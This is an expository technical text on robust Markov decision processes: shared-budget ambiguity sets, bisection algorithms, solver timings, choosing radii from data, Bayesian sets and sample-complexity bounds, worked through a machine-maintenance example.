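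Ordinary Markov decision processes avoid this problem because they are linear programs, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The planner minimises the sum of the values, subject to one linear constraint for each state and action. This doesn't carry over to the robust problem, because the ordinary operator is a maximum of linear functions of v and therefore convex, whereas the robust operator is a maximum of minimums, which is neither convex nor concave in general.

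Grand-Clément derives a linear program for balls with flat faces, but it has a separate block of variables for every policy that fixes one action per state. A problem with 64 states and two actions would need 2⁶⁴ blocks. Ho and colleagues describe a convex formulation that Grand-Clément and Petrik published in 2024, which covers more general sets but is also impractical because it relies on exponentially large coefficients. Ho and colleagues see it as a possible way to prove that robust Markov decision processes can be solved in polynomial time, which they describe as still unproven.

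### When the actions in a state share a budget

With a separate ball for every row, nature can make every action in a state as bad as possible at once. An s-rectangular set limits this by giving each state a single budget κ for all its actions:

Σ over actions a of D(p_a, q_a) ≤ κ

Here q_a is the nominal row for action a, and p_a is the row that nature chooses. Nature can now damage one action badly or several actions slightly. The contraction property still holds and value iteration still works, but the planner may do better by randomizing over actions.

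In this example, a state has two actions, there is no immediate reward or discounting, and the chi-squared budget is 0.2. Action A leads to a next state worth 0 or 10, each with nominal probability ½, so its mean and standard deviation are both 5. Action B leads to one worth 2 or 6, also with nominal probability ½ each, so its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2.

If the planner commits to A, nature uses the whole budget on A, and the worst case is 5 − √0.2 × 5 = 2.76. Committing to B gives 4 − √0.2 × 2 = 3.11. If the planner instead picks A with probability 0.295 and B otherwise, nature must divide the budget before knowing which action will be picked, and the worst case rises to 3.38. With a separate ball of radius 0.2 for each action, the planner could guarantee at most 3.11, with or without randomising.

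The gain from randomising depends on nature fixing its response before the random draw. Randomised policies can also be awkward in practice. Grand-Clément gives the example of health care, where a doctor would have to explain why a random number generator helped choose the treatment.

### Turning the shared budget into row problems

The update in each state is now a max-min problem over all the actions together. Ho and colleagues (2022, 2026) split it back into single-row problems. They first use the minimax theorem to swap the order, so that nature picks the rows and the planner then takes the best action. The solution is the smallest θ for which nature can keep every action's value at or below θ without exceeding its budget.

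For a proposed θ, the method computes the smallest divergence that brings each action's mean down to θ, then adds these divergences. If the total is at most κ, nature can hold the planner to θ, so the robust value is at most θ; otherwise it is higher. Bisection on θ then finds the robust value.

For chi-squared balls without clipping, the smallest divergence is the squared drop in the mean divided by the variance, or zero if the mean is already at or below θ. In the example this gives

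| θ | Divergence for A | Divergence for B | Total | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.153 | Answer is at most 3.5 |
| 2.75 | 0.203 | 0.391 | 0.593 | Answer is above 2.75 |
| 3.125 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.332 | Answer is above 3.125 |
| 3.3825 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.200 | Answer is 3.3825 |

The same calculation gives the planner's probability of choosing each action, which is proportional to the rate at which that action's divergence rises as θ falls. For chi-squared, this rate is proportional to (mean − θ)/variance, which is 1.6175/25 = 0.065 for A and 0.6175/4 = 0.154 for B. The probabilities are therefore 0.295 and 0.705. An action whose nominal mean is below θ gets probability zero.

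If the row problems are solved only approximately, a smaller budget κ requires a finer tolerance. To compute the update to within ε, Ho and colleagues solve each row problem to within εκ/(2AR + Aε), where A is the number of actions and R is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. With ten actions, R = 100, κ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this tolerance is about one millionth. The running time grows only logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks.

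The table gives the order of the running time for updating all S states once, leaving out logarithmic factors that depend on the accuracy.

| Ambiguity set | Time for one sweep |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary planning) | S²A |
| Chi-squared, separate ball for each row | S²A |
| Chi-squared, shared budget | S²A log S |
| KL, shared budget | S²A log A |
| Weighted 1-norm, shared budget | S²A log S |
| Weighted 2-norm, shared budget | S³A |
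| Any of the shared budgets, general interior-point solver | S³A³ |

### Measured speeds

Ho and colleagues compared their 2026 algorithms with the commercial solvers CPLEX, Gurobi and MOSEK on random problems with 10 to 100 states and either 10 actions or as many actions as states. Each row could reach 30% of the states, rewards were uniform between 0 and 1, and γ was 0.99. They set the radii to match a total variation of 0.05 per row, which gave a KL radius of 0.005. All programs ran on one processor thread, and value iteration stopped when the change fell to 0.00001. The table shows the time in seconds of complete runs on the largest problems.

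| Set and problem size | Ho and colleagues | CPLEX | Gurobi | MOSEK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm, 100 states, 10 actions | 23 | 1,272 | 1,081 | 2,935 |
| 1-norm, 100 states, 100 actions | 104 | 16,941 | 32,160 | 33,363 |
| 2-norm, 100 states, 10 actions | 161 | 2,859 | 1,282 | 834 |
| KL, 100 states, 10 actions | 160 | – | – | 11,914 |
| KL, 100 states, 100 actions | 547 | – | – | failed |

Of the three solvers, only MOSEK supports the logarithms in the KL divergence, and it ran into numerical problems on KL instances with 30 or more states and as many actions. The gains range from about 5 times for the 2-norm to more than 300 times for the 1-norm.

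The new algorithm compares less well with an older method specialised for the 1-norm, a homotopy method by the same three researchers that follows the solution as the budget grows from zero. The new algorithm was 41 times as fast on the random problem with 100 states and 100 actions, but the older method was faster on all 15 standard test problems, which include card games, inventory control and machine replacement. On the slowest of these, a taxi-routing problem, the older method took 31 seconds and the new one took 560. This may be because many of the standard problems have only a few possible next states per row. For problems with such sparse rows and a 1-norm set, the homotopy method is probably the better first choice.

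The 2022 paper by Ho and colleagues includes experiments on chi-squared sets, which the 2026 experiments leave out. With 300 states and 300 actions, one chi-squared update took 26 milliseconds, against 1,909 for MOSEK. A KL update on problems of the same size took 176 milliseconds, about seven times as long. For KL, Ho and colleagues also tested a first-order method by Grand-Clément and Kroer, which takes many quick gradient steps instead of solving each update. It was about 8 times slower by the third iteration and about 24 times slower by the fifth, because its steps take longer as the run continues.

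Neither paper times ordinary value iteration. Ho and colleagues compare only the order of the running time, and conclude that robust planning is often just a logarithmic factor slower. That factor isn't small in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, values can reach 100, and finding θ to within 0.00001 takes 24 halvings. Each halving requires solving a new row problem for every action, so an update with a shared budget probably takes dozens of times as much computation as an ordinary one. With a separate chi-squared ball for each row, there is no search over θ, and the extra computation is much smaller.

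### Long-run average reward

Some systems run for so long that their owners care about the average reward per period rather than a discounted total. If the machine always runs and fails with probability p, a fraction 1/(1 + p) of the periods start with a working machine, and the average reward is

(10 − 20p) / (1 + p)

Always maintaining earns 5 per period, so under the average-reward criterion, running is better while p is below 0.2. For a general discount factor γ, running is better while γp is below 0.2, which gives the threshold of p = 0.222 at γ = 0.9. The chi-squared radius at which maintaining becomes better is 0.166 for γ = 0.9 and 0.111 for average reward. At a radius of 0.15, a planner with γ = 0.9 therefore runs the machine, while a planner who maximizes average reward maintains it.

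Value iteration doesn't carry over directly. With γ = 1, the contraction proof shows only that errors don't grow, and the values increase by roughly the average reward in every sweep. There is no unique fixed point either, because adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the result. The planner instead looks for an average reward g and relative values h that satisfy

g + h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + worst-case mean of h ]

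Only differences between the relative values matter. In the machine example at ρ = 0.1, the gap in value between the working and failed states is 30 after one sweep from zero, then 25, 25.13 and 25.10, and converges to 25.11. The average reward is this gap minus the repair cost of 20, or 5.11.

The gaps settle here because both states lead mostly to the same next state. More generally, suppose any two rows in the ambiguity set overlap by at least β, meaning their total variation distance is at most 1 − β. Then each sweep multiplies the spread of the errors, the largest minus the smallest, by at most 1 − β. This is because, for any value vectors u and v, Tu − Tv in each state lies between two averages of u − v, each under some row in the set. Averages under rows that overlap by at least β differ by at most 1 − β times the spread of u − v.

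Each row in a chi-squared ball is within ½√ρ of its nominal row in total variation, so the overlap of two rows is at most √ρ below the overlap of their nominal rows. If every pair of nominal rows overlaps by more than √ρ, the errors still shrink. The smallest overlap in the machine's nominal model is 0.9, so at ρ = 0.1 the contraction factor is at most 0.1 + √0.1, or about 0.42.

Large problems rarely meet this condition, because distant states often have no next state in common. The sweeps can then fail to converge. If the machine failed after every run and the planner had no other choice, the gap would alternate between 0 and 30 forever.

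The worst case is also harder to handle under the average criterion. Suppose a machine earns 10 per period until it fails, and nobody can repair it. If it never fails, its average reward is 10, but with any positive failure probability the average is 0. The discounted value doesn't jump in this way. With γ = 0.9, a failure probability of 0.001 lowers it only from 100 to 99.1. Because of such jumps, Grand-Clément's 2026 notes don't guarantee that a worst-case kernel exists under the average criterion, even when the ambiguity set includes its boundary. The lowest average may be a limit that nature can approach but not reach.

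Grand-Clément connects these problems to stochastic games. A separate ball for every row corresponds to a perfect-information game, in which nature responds after seeing the planner's action. A shared budget corresponds to a concurrent game, in which the planner and nature choose at the same time.

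## Setting the radius from data

The machine's best plan changes from running to maintaining at a chi-squared radius of about 0.166, so a planner who has only a record of past runs needs a rule for choosing the radius from that record. The standard rule uses a 95% confidence region, a set computed from the data by a method whose sets contain the true distribution in 95% of repeated samples.

### The confidence-region recipe

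Suppose the planner has observed one state and action n times, and k next states are possible. The nominal row q contains the observed frequencies. For large n, the product of n and the chi-squared divergence of the true row from q approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of k − 1 squared standard normal variables. The number is k − 1 because the errors in the k frequencies add up to zero. If Q is the 95% quantile of this distribution, the value it stays below 95% of the time, a 95% region has

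chi-squared radius = Q/n and KL radius = Q/(2n)

The KL radius is half the chi-squared radius because, when p is close to q, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence. More generally, any smooth f-divergence is then about f″(1)/2 times the chi-squared divergence, where f″(1) is the curvature of f at 1. The curvature is 2 for (t − 1)² and 1 for t log t. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives the general radius, f″(1)Q/(2n). This formula doesn't apply to total variation, because its f has a corner at t = 1.

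| Possible next states | 95% quantile | Chi-squared radius, n = 30 | KL radius, n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.84 | 0.128 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 5.99 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 9.49 | 0.316 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 16.92 | 0.564 | 0.282 |
| 100 | 123.2 | 4.11 | 2.05 |

Counts of 3, 9 and 18 in 30 observations give the example row q = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The recipe gives a chi-squared radius of 5.99/30 ≈ 0.20 and a KL radius of 0.10, and the corresponding worst-case values are 6.0 and 5.9.

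### Mixing up the two radii

Using the KL radius in a chi-squared ball makes the set too small. At a chi-squared radius of 0.1, the worst case is 7.5 − √(0.1 × 11.25) = 6.44 instead of 6.0. For large n, that ball contains the true row only about 78% of the time. With ten possible next states, the same mistake lowers coverage from 95% to about 50%.

Iyengar's report derives the KL radius Q/(2n), uses the same number as the radius of a chi-squared ball, and calls the result a conservative approximation of the KL ball. This is misleading because the chi-squared ball lies inside the KL ball of the same radius, so it protects against fewer models. In optimisation, shrinking the decision maker's set of choices is conservative, but the ambiguity set contains nature's choices.

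Iyengar also proposes an L1 ball meant to contain the KL ball of radius t. Its printed radius, √(2t log 2), comes from a version of Pinsker's inequality for divergences in bits, while the rest of the report uses natural logarithms. The radius should be √(2t), so the printed one is about 17% too small.

For papers that halve the chi-squared divergence, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, the correct chi-squared radius is Q/(2n).

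### The machine after 20 runs and after 100

The running machine has two possible next states, so Q is 3.84. Its worst-case failure probability is the estimated probability plus √(3.84/n) times the standard deviation of the failure indicator. The estimated failure probability is 0.1 in every row of the table.

| Failures and runs | Radius | Worst failure probability | Robust value of running | Best action |
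|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.384 | 0.286 | 38.6 | Maintain |
| 2 in 20 | 0.192 | 0.231 | 48.3 | Maintain |
| 3 in 30 | 0.128 | 0.207 | 52.8 | Run |
| 10 in 100 | 0.038 | 0.159 | 62.5 | Run |
| 100 in 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.119 | 71.1 | Run |

As the sample size n grows, the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the gap between the estimate and the worst case shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data narrows the gap by a factor of ten.

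If the ambiguity set contains the true transition probabilities with a given probability, then the chosen policy's expected return is at least its robust value with at least that probability. For example, after ten failures in 100 runs, the planner can be roughly 95% confident that running the machine is worth at least 62.5 on average.

Ordinary planning from the same data gives no such floor. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, constructs a small example with costs instead of rewards, so the floor on reward becomes a ceiling on cost. The cost that ordinary planning computes is a valid ceiling with probability exactly 0.5 for every odd sample size, and at most 0.75 however large the sample.

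The 95% coverage is only approximate in small samples. If the machine's true failure probability is 0.25, the upper limit of the ball from 20 runs is 0.231 or lower about 9% of the time, whereas the upper limit of a two-sided 95% region should be too low about 2.5% of the time. The limit also depends on the divergence at this sample size. After two failures in 20 runs, it is 0.253 for the KL ball and 0.278 for the KL ball with the arguments of the divergence reversed. After ten failures in 100 runs, all three limits are within about 0.01 of one another.

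For a row with two outcomes, the planner can avoid the approximation by finding the failure probability at which the chance of two or fewer failures in 20 runs is 5%. That probability is 0.283. Running is then worth 39.1, so maintenance is clearly the more cautious choice.

### Covering every row at once

Only one row of the machine example is uncertain. A problem with 64 states and two actions has 128 rows. If each row has its own independent 95% region, all 128 regions contain their true rows with probability 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.14%.

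The usual remedy is the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one region missing is at most the sum of the individual chances. To be 95% sure that every region contains its true row, the planner allows each of the 128 rows a miss probability of 0.05/128. For three next states, the quantile is −2 log of the miss probability, so it rises from 5.99 to 15.7. With 30 observations per row, the radius grows from 0.20 to 0.52, and the worst case of the example row falls from 6.0 to 5.07. The quantile grows only with the logarithm of the number of rows, but almost in proportion to the number of next states.

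The radius also varies from row to row, because n is the number of observations of that state and action. A row with three possible next states and three observations has a radius of 2.0, ten times its radius with 30 observations. Rarely observed actions therefore look bad in the robust plan, even if their few outcomes were good.

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe a region that is valid at every sample size. It bounds the L1 distance by

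√( (2/n) log( SA 2^S / δ ) )

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the chance that any row's region misses. For a single row with three next states, 30 observations and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.58, a total variation radius of 0.29. The worst case is then 4.6 instead of 6.0. The square of this radius grows in proportion to S, so each row needs observations in proportion to S. As the number of rows grows with S too, the whole data set has to grow roughly with S².

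One way to make the ambiguity set less conservative when it must cover many rows is to let the actions in a state share a divergence budget. If two actions each have three next states and 30 observations, the sum of their chi-squared divergences, multiplied by 30, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, so a 95% budget is 9.49/30 ≈ 0.32. Separate balls with the same joint confidence need a radius of about 0.245 each, which allows a total divergence of 0.49.

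The other is to model the source of the randomness directly. Ramani writes the next state as a known function of the state, the action and a random disturbance, such as customer demand, whose distribution is unknown. Every observation then helps estimate the same distribution, and only one ball, centred on the estimate, has to contain the true distribution.

### Next states that never appeared

The method fails when a possible next state is missing from the sample, because every distribution in a chi-squared or KL ball gives that state zero probability. A machine with a true failure probability of 0.1 completes 20 runs without a failure about 12% of the time. The ball then allows only a failure probability of zero, and the computed value of running the machine is 100.

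The same problem affects the rows that the machine example treats as certain. If 20 maintained machines all kept working, any failure probability up to 0.139 would still give that record at least a 5% chance. The reversed KL ball, which can give unseen states positive probability, allows a failure probability up to 0.092. The planner can also add a small count to every possible next state before computing the frequencies, which amounts to assuming a prior distribution.

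By contrast, Petrik and Russell treat every transition missing from the data as impossible in their experiments, to keep the L1 regions from becoming too large. This is safe only for transitions that are in fact impossible.

### Why a confidence region is larger than necessary

A region that contains the true row protects every policy and every possible vector of next-state values at once. The planner uses one policy and one vector, the robust values v̂ that the calculation returns. Petrik and Russell point out that the floor holds if, in every row the policy uses,

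worst-case mean of v̂ ≤ true mean of v̂

The true row can lie outside the set and still satisfy this inequality. By monotonicity, if the inequality holds in every such row, the robust value is at most the true value.

For a fixed vector v, the error in q matters only through its effect on the mean of v. In the example, the estimated mean is 7.5 with a standard error of √(11.25/30) = 0.61. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 7.5 − 1.645 × 0.61 = 6.49, compared with 6.0 from the confidence region. Since the chi-squared ball subtracts √(ρ × variance) from the mean, the matching radius is 1.645²/n = 2.71/n, however many next states there are. For a two-sided 95% interval, the radius is 3.84/n, where 3.84 is the 95% chi-squared quantile with one degree of freedom.

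Lam tested this on a newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing the demand. The order quantity was fixed, and demand took one of k values. Each of 1,000 trials drew 30 observations and used a reversed KL ball to compute a 95% interval for the expected loss. With k − 1 degrees of freedom, the intervals contained the true expected loss in 99.6% of trials for k = 5 and in every trial for k = 10 or more. With one degree of freedom, they contained it in about 94% to 96% of trials. When demand was continuous and the sample had only 20 observations, coverage with one degree of freedom dropped to 91.9%.

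With ten possible next states, a ball of radius 3.84/n contains the true row only about 8% of the time, yet its worst case is still a reliable bound on the mean of a fixed v. If the goal is to bound that mean, the mistaken chi-squared radius of 0.1 in the example is large enough for a 95% lower bound, since it equals 3.00/30 and the requirement is 2.71/30. This is luck, because at 99% confidence the same mistake gives 4.61/30, which is less than the required 5.41/30.

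The smaller radius is justified when v is fixed before the planner sees the data, but here v depends on the data. Lam shows that a bound that must hold for all decisions simultaneously needs a quantile larger than 3.84, by an amount that depends on how much the outcomes of different decisions vary together. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove that 3.84/n still gives exact 95% coverage in large samples for the value of the best decision, provided that decision is unique. Both results are for problems with a single decision to make. In a Markov decision process, v̂ depends on the estimated rows of the whole model, so using the smaller radius there relies on an analogy with the single-decision case.

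The formulas in Duchi and colleagues also need a scaling check. They assume a curvature of 2, but the printed family of divergences has a factor of 2 in the wrong place. For chi-squared, it gives ¼(t − 1)² instead of (t − 1)², so a planner who copies it gets a ball with four times the intended radius.

### Bayesian sets

A Bayesian planner updates a prior distribution over the possible rows with the data to get a posterior. Given the data, v̂ is a fixed vector and only the true row is random, so the dependence of v̂ on the data causes no difficulty.

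The direct Bayesian version of the confidence region is a ball around the posterior mean. Petrik and Russell find its radius by simulation:

1. Draw many rows from the posterior distribution.
2. Compute the distance of each one from the posterior mean.
3. Sort the distances and take the smallest radius that leaves out a share of at most δ/(SA).

They use L1 balls, but the same procedure works for a chi-squared ball.

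This set still protects against every value vector, so they also propose an algorithm called RSVF that fits the set only to the value vectors that arise in solving the robust problem. For a given row and vector v, it finds the level that the true mean of v exceeds with posterior probability 1 − δ/(SA). A set is safe for v if it contains at least one distribution under which the mean of v is at or below that level. The algorithm builds the smallest L1 ball that is safe for a short list of vectors, solves the robust problem, adds the resulting values to the list and repeats until the ball is safe for the values it produces. This loop may never stop, in which case the planner can return to the ordinary Bayesian ball for the rows that fail.

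In the example, a uniform prior adds one observation to each count, giving (4, 10, 19). The posterior average of the mean next-state value is 7.27, and the true mean exceeds about 6.2 with posterior probability 95%. This lower bound is somewhat higher than the 6.0 from the confidence region, even though the prior lowers the estimate from 7.5.

Petrik and Russell compared the methods on simulated data with a target failure rate of 5%. For a single row with five next states, the L1 regions and the Bayesian balls never produced a floor above the true value, while RSVF did so about 5% of the time, as intended. On RiverSwim, a standard test problem, and on a model of a growing animal population, none of the robust methods ever failed. RSVF gave the tightest floors there, but it was still too cautious, since it never failed when a failure rate of 5% or more was allowed. Two likely reasons are the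 union bound and rectangularity, which lets every row be at its worst simultaneously.

Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives formulas that need no simulation. If N is the number of observations plus the prior counts and ε is the allowed chance of failure, the radii are

- (1/ε − 1)/(N + 1) for a chi-squared ball
- log(1/ε)/N for a reversed KL ball

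Neither radius grows with the number of next states, whereas Gupta proves that confidence regions widen, relative to the smallest possible set, in proportion to the square root of that number. The chi-squared formula is loose, though. At ε = 0.05 it gives 19/34 = 0.56 for the example, nearly three times the confidence-region radius, and in large samples it gives a smaller radius than the confidence region only when a row has at least 12 next states. The KL formula does better, with a numerator of 3.00 for any number of next states. The confidence region's numerator is also 3.00 for three next states, but it is 15.1 for 20.

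Gupta suggests replacing the KL set with a chi-squared set of the same radius to make the computation easier. This repeats the factor-of-two mistake, because the chi-squared radius should be twice as large.

The guarantee is also narrower than that of a confidence region. It holds for each decision separately, and only for quantities concave in the unknown probabilities. The mean of a fixed v qualifies because it is linear, but a policy's discounted value is generally not concave in the whole model, so a planner has to apply the result row by row. Gupta shows that the size advantage disappears if the guarantee must cover even one particular convex quadratic function.

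The probability in a Bayesian guarantee also means something different from the probability in a confidence region. For a manufacturer with thousands of machine types, a 95% confidence region ensures that at most 5% of types with the same true failure probability get a false floor. In the Bayesian guarantee, the 5% limit applies to types with the same record, such as two failures in 20 runs, and depends on the prior matching how failure probabilities vary across types. Dellaporta and O'Hara (2024) warn that decisions are likely to be too optimistic when there are few observations and the prior is too concentrated.

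Fitting the set to the objective also works without a prior. *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2023) uses the structure of the cost function to design the set for problems with a single decision.

### Choosing the radius on held-out data

A planner with plenty of data can test candidate radii directly by solving the robust problem on one part of the data and checking on another part whether the guaranteed floor holds. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) similarly uses held-out data to set the radius for a chosen coverage rate. It builds on conformal prediction, which gives finite-sample coverage guarantees without assuming any particular distribution.

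Picking the radius with the highest held-out reward may produce a good policy, but it gives no reason to trust the robust value as a lower bound on that policy's reward. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead selects the radius by how often the robust value is a valid bound on separate batches of data. It solves the problem again at every candidate radius, because a larger radius changes the decision and doesn't always improve coverage. It also keeps large radii among the candidates however much data there is, because candidates that shrank as the sample grew would exclude the radii needed to cover a persistent error in the model.

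In a Markov decision process, the natural check is to test the inequality for v̂ above on held-out transitions, which give an unbiased estimate of a row's true mean of v̂. That estimate has its own sampling error, so if the held-out batch is as large as the planning sample, a radius that makes the floor hold in 95% of batches must cover both errors, which makes the margin about √2 times as wide as necessary. Twenty runs of one machine are too few to split, so the exact binomial limit is a better guide.

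### When the error comes from the simulator

All these formulas shrink the radius as n grows. That is right when the data come from the system the planner will control, but wrong when they come from a simulator. After 10,000 simulated runs with 1,000 failures, the chi-squared radius is 0.0004 and the worst-case failure probability is 0.106. If real machines fail with probability 0.25, the region is small but excludes the true probability.

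Ramani bounds the loss from using a robust policy in a system other than the one that produced the data, and separates the two errors in that bound. One part depends on the radius and can vanish as the sample grows, while the other measures the difference between the two systems and does not shrink with more sampling. Xu and colleagues list sources of such differences in robotics, including approximations in the model, changes over time and deliberate interference. They treat the radius as a design parameter instead of estimating it.

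A planner can still choose it on evidence. For the machine, suppose engineers think the real failure probability could be as high as x. The radius that just admits x is

ρ = (x − 0.1)² / 0.09

which is 0.028 for x = 0.15 and 0.11 for x = 0.2. With more next states, the planner can write down several plausible rows, for example from different sites, seasons or simulator settings, and use the largest divergence from the nominal row.

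The ball then also contains every other row at the same distance, including ones that nobody considers plausible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) avoids this by replacing the ball with the set of mixtures of the plausible kernels, such as one kernel for each demand regime. The set is larger when the kernels differ more. If three sites report failure probabilities of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.16, the set covers 0.08 to 0.16 and running is worth at least 62.2.

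Sampling error and a simulator gap often occur together. Their total variation radii can be added because total variation obeys the triangle inequality. Chi-squared and KL divergences don't, so the planner should find the most extreme plausible row and compute its divergence from the nominal one. Suppose ten failures in 100 laboratory runs give an upper limit of 0.159 on the failure probability, and machines fail up to 1.5 times as often in the field. The extreme failure probability is then 0.238, which raises the chi-squared radius from 0.038 for sampling error alone to 0.21 and changes the robust plan from running to maintaining.

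## How many samples a robust plan needs

When the nominal model is a simulator, the radius of the ambiguity set comes from a judgement about how far the real system may differ from the simulator. Drawing more samples estimates the nominal model more precisely but doesn't shrink the set. The planner has to decide how many samples are enough.

The usual setting is a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the planner asks for. The planner draws N samples for each of the SA rows. The observed frequencies become the estimated rows q̂, and the planner solves the robust problem with a ball of fixed radius ρ around each one. The resulting policy is accurate to ε if, from every starting state,

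best robust value − robust value of the policy ≤ ε

Both values are defined using balls around the simulator's true transition rows, so ε measures only sampling error, not how well the radius suits the real system. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

An upper bound on sample complexity is a number of samples that is enough for every problem of a given size. A lower bound is a number below which every method fails on at least one problem. The bounds below omit constant and logarithmic factors.

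### Why the dual makes the error manageable

Take one row and a fixed value vector v. The sampling error in the update is the difference between two minima, one over the ball around q and one over the ball around q̂. The dual turns each minimum into a maximum over one number α of a function g that depends on the row only through averages. Two maxima can't differ by more than the largest gap between the two functions, so

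error in the worst case ≤ max over α of the gap between g(α) under q̂ and g(α) under q

For total variation, g(α) is the mean of min(v, α) minus the penalty ρ(α − min v). The penalty is the same for q̂ and q, so it cancels when their values of g are subtracted, which leaves the error of an ordinary sample average. The bound has to hold for every α at once, but g changes by no more than α does, so a proof only has to check a fine grid of values. This adds a logarithmic factor to the number of samples. Bounding the distance between q̂ and q directly would require N to grow with S, and the total number of samples to grow with S²A instead of SA.

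The effective horizon multiplies the sampling error of a single update, as it does the error of an inexact inner search. If v* stands for the true robust values and v̂ for the computed ones,

distance from v̂ to v* ≤ (one-step error at v*) / (1 − γ)

This is useful because v*, unlike the chosen policy, doesn't depend on the samples. For the policy, the general bound on the loss from using slightly wrong values would add another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Li and colleagues avoid this factor by bounding the one-step error for all policies at once, so their bound for the policy is only twice their bound for the values.

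### The benchmark from ordinary planning

Ordinary planning from a generative model needs about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples in total. A crude calculation gives a fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). If next-state values vary by up to 1/(1 − γ), the one-step error is about 1/((1 − γ)√N), and the effective horizon multiplies it by another 1/(1 − γ). But the values can't vary that much in every period. The discounted total itself lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so its variance is at most of order 1/(1 − γ)². That variance is spread over about 1/(1 − γ) periods, which leaves about 1/(1 − γ) for each. At γ = 0.99 the typical standard deviation in one period is therefore about 10 instead of 100, and the benchmark is a million samples per row for ε = 1.

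### One rare failure under each ball

Suppose a machine earns 1 in every period until it breaks permanently, with γ = 0.99 and a nominal failure probability of 0.0001. A million samples contain about 100 failures, give or take 10, so an estimate of 0.00011 would be within ordinary sampling error. The table shows the effect of this error. The three balls have roughly comparable radii, since a chi-squared ball of radius 0.2 lies inside a total variation ball of radius 0.22 and resembles a KL ball of radius 0.1.

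| Plan | Worst failure probability | Rise if the estimate is 0.00011 | Value | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 99.0 | 0.10 |
| Total variation, 0.22 | 0.2201 | 0.00001 | 4.4 | 0.0002 |
| Chi-squared, 0.2 | 0.0046 | 0.00023 | 68.8 | 1.05 |
| KL, 0.1 | 0.0226 | 0.00040 | 30.9 | 0.37 |

Under total variation, nature adds 0.22 to the failure probability whatever the estimate is, so the sampling error passes through unchanged. Under chi-squared, nature adds about √(ρx) to a small failure probability x. The standard error of the estimate is √(x/N), and it turns into an error of about

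√(x/N) + √ρ / (2√N)

in the worst-case probability. The second term doesn't shrink as the failure becomes rarer. The KL error grows. If the failure probability falls to 0.00001, a million samples still give a typical chi-squared error of about 0.00023, while the KL error rises to about 0.00067.

### Total variation: never harder, often easier

With total variation balls, the planner needs about

SA / ((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, ρ} ε²)

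samples. Shi and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds in 2023. Below a radius of 1 − γ, robust planning needs as many samples as ordinary planning, and above it the number falls in proportion to 1/ρ.

The saving comes from the range of the robust values. In every state, nature can send a share ρ of the probability to the worst state in the whole problem, which pulls all the values together. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest robust values, this gives R ≤ 1 + γ(1 − ρ)R, so

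R ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ρ))

At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, robust values have a range of at most 4.8, compared with 100 for ordinary values. Smaller differences in value between next states mean less sampling noise.

The argument requires every row to have the same radius. If the planner trusts some rows completely, one state can earn 1 forever and another 0 forever, and the range of values is 100 again. The same happens if the planner forbids probability on states that the nominal model excludes, because the rows of both states then stay fixed at any radius. Part of the saving also comes from an easier target, since an error of ε = 1 is about 21% of the range when the values differ by 4.8 but only 1% when they differ by 100.

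### Chi-squared: never easier

The current bounds are in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, which replaces the looser ones that Shi and colleagues gave in 2023. As multiples of the ordinary benchmark, they are

- lower bound: 1 + ρ/(1 − γ)
- upper bound: 1 + max{√ρ, ρ}/(1 − γ)

The calculation for the rare failure gives the same factor as the lower bound. A breakdown can reduce the value by up to 1/(1 − γ) and the error recurs over 1/(1 − γ) periods, so a one-step error of √ρ/√N in the probability becomes an error of √ρ/((1 − γ)²√N) in the value. Reducing the value error to ε takes ρ/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples per row, which is ρ/(1 − γ) times the benchmark.

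The hardest problems for chi-squared and ordinary planners are different. Among machines like the one above, the hardest case for an ordinary planner is a failure probability of about 0.003, where its typical error after a million samples is 0.32. The chi-squared error of 1.05 is about 3.3 times as large, so a chi-squared planner would need roughly 11 times as many samples to match the ordinary planner's accuracy.

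The upper and lower bounds agree when the radius ρ is at most about (1 − γ)² or at least about 1. In between, they differ by a factor of at most about √(1/(1 − γ)), which is 10 at γ = 0.99. The √ρ in the upper bound probably comes from comparing the variance of the values under the nominal row with their variance under the worst row. These variances can differ by √ρ times the squared range of the values. Nobody has shown whether any problem needs as many samples as the upper bound.

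The lower bound keeps growing with ρ because the hard problem also changes with ρ. If every possible next state had a nominal probability of at least 1/(1 + ρ), nature could choose the worst one with certainty, and the planner would only have to learn which next states are possible. A problem that is hard at a large radius must therefore have some possible next states with nominal probabilities below 1/(1 + ρ).

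The upper bounds for total variation and chi-squared both hold for any method that solves the estimated problem accurately enough. But the monograph's theorems give the number of sweeps of value iteration as a constant times log(N/(1 − γ)), which is too few because the number has to grow with the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 and N = 10⁶ the logarithm is about 18, so a reward 500 periods away would have no effect on the plan unless the unspecified constant were large. Wang uses log(24/((1 − γ)²ε))/(−log γ) sweeps, which is about 1,233 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

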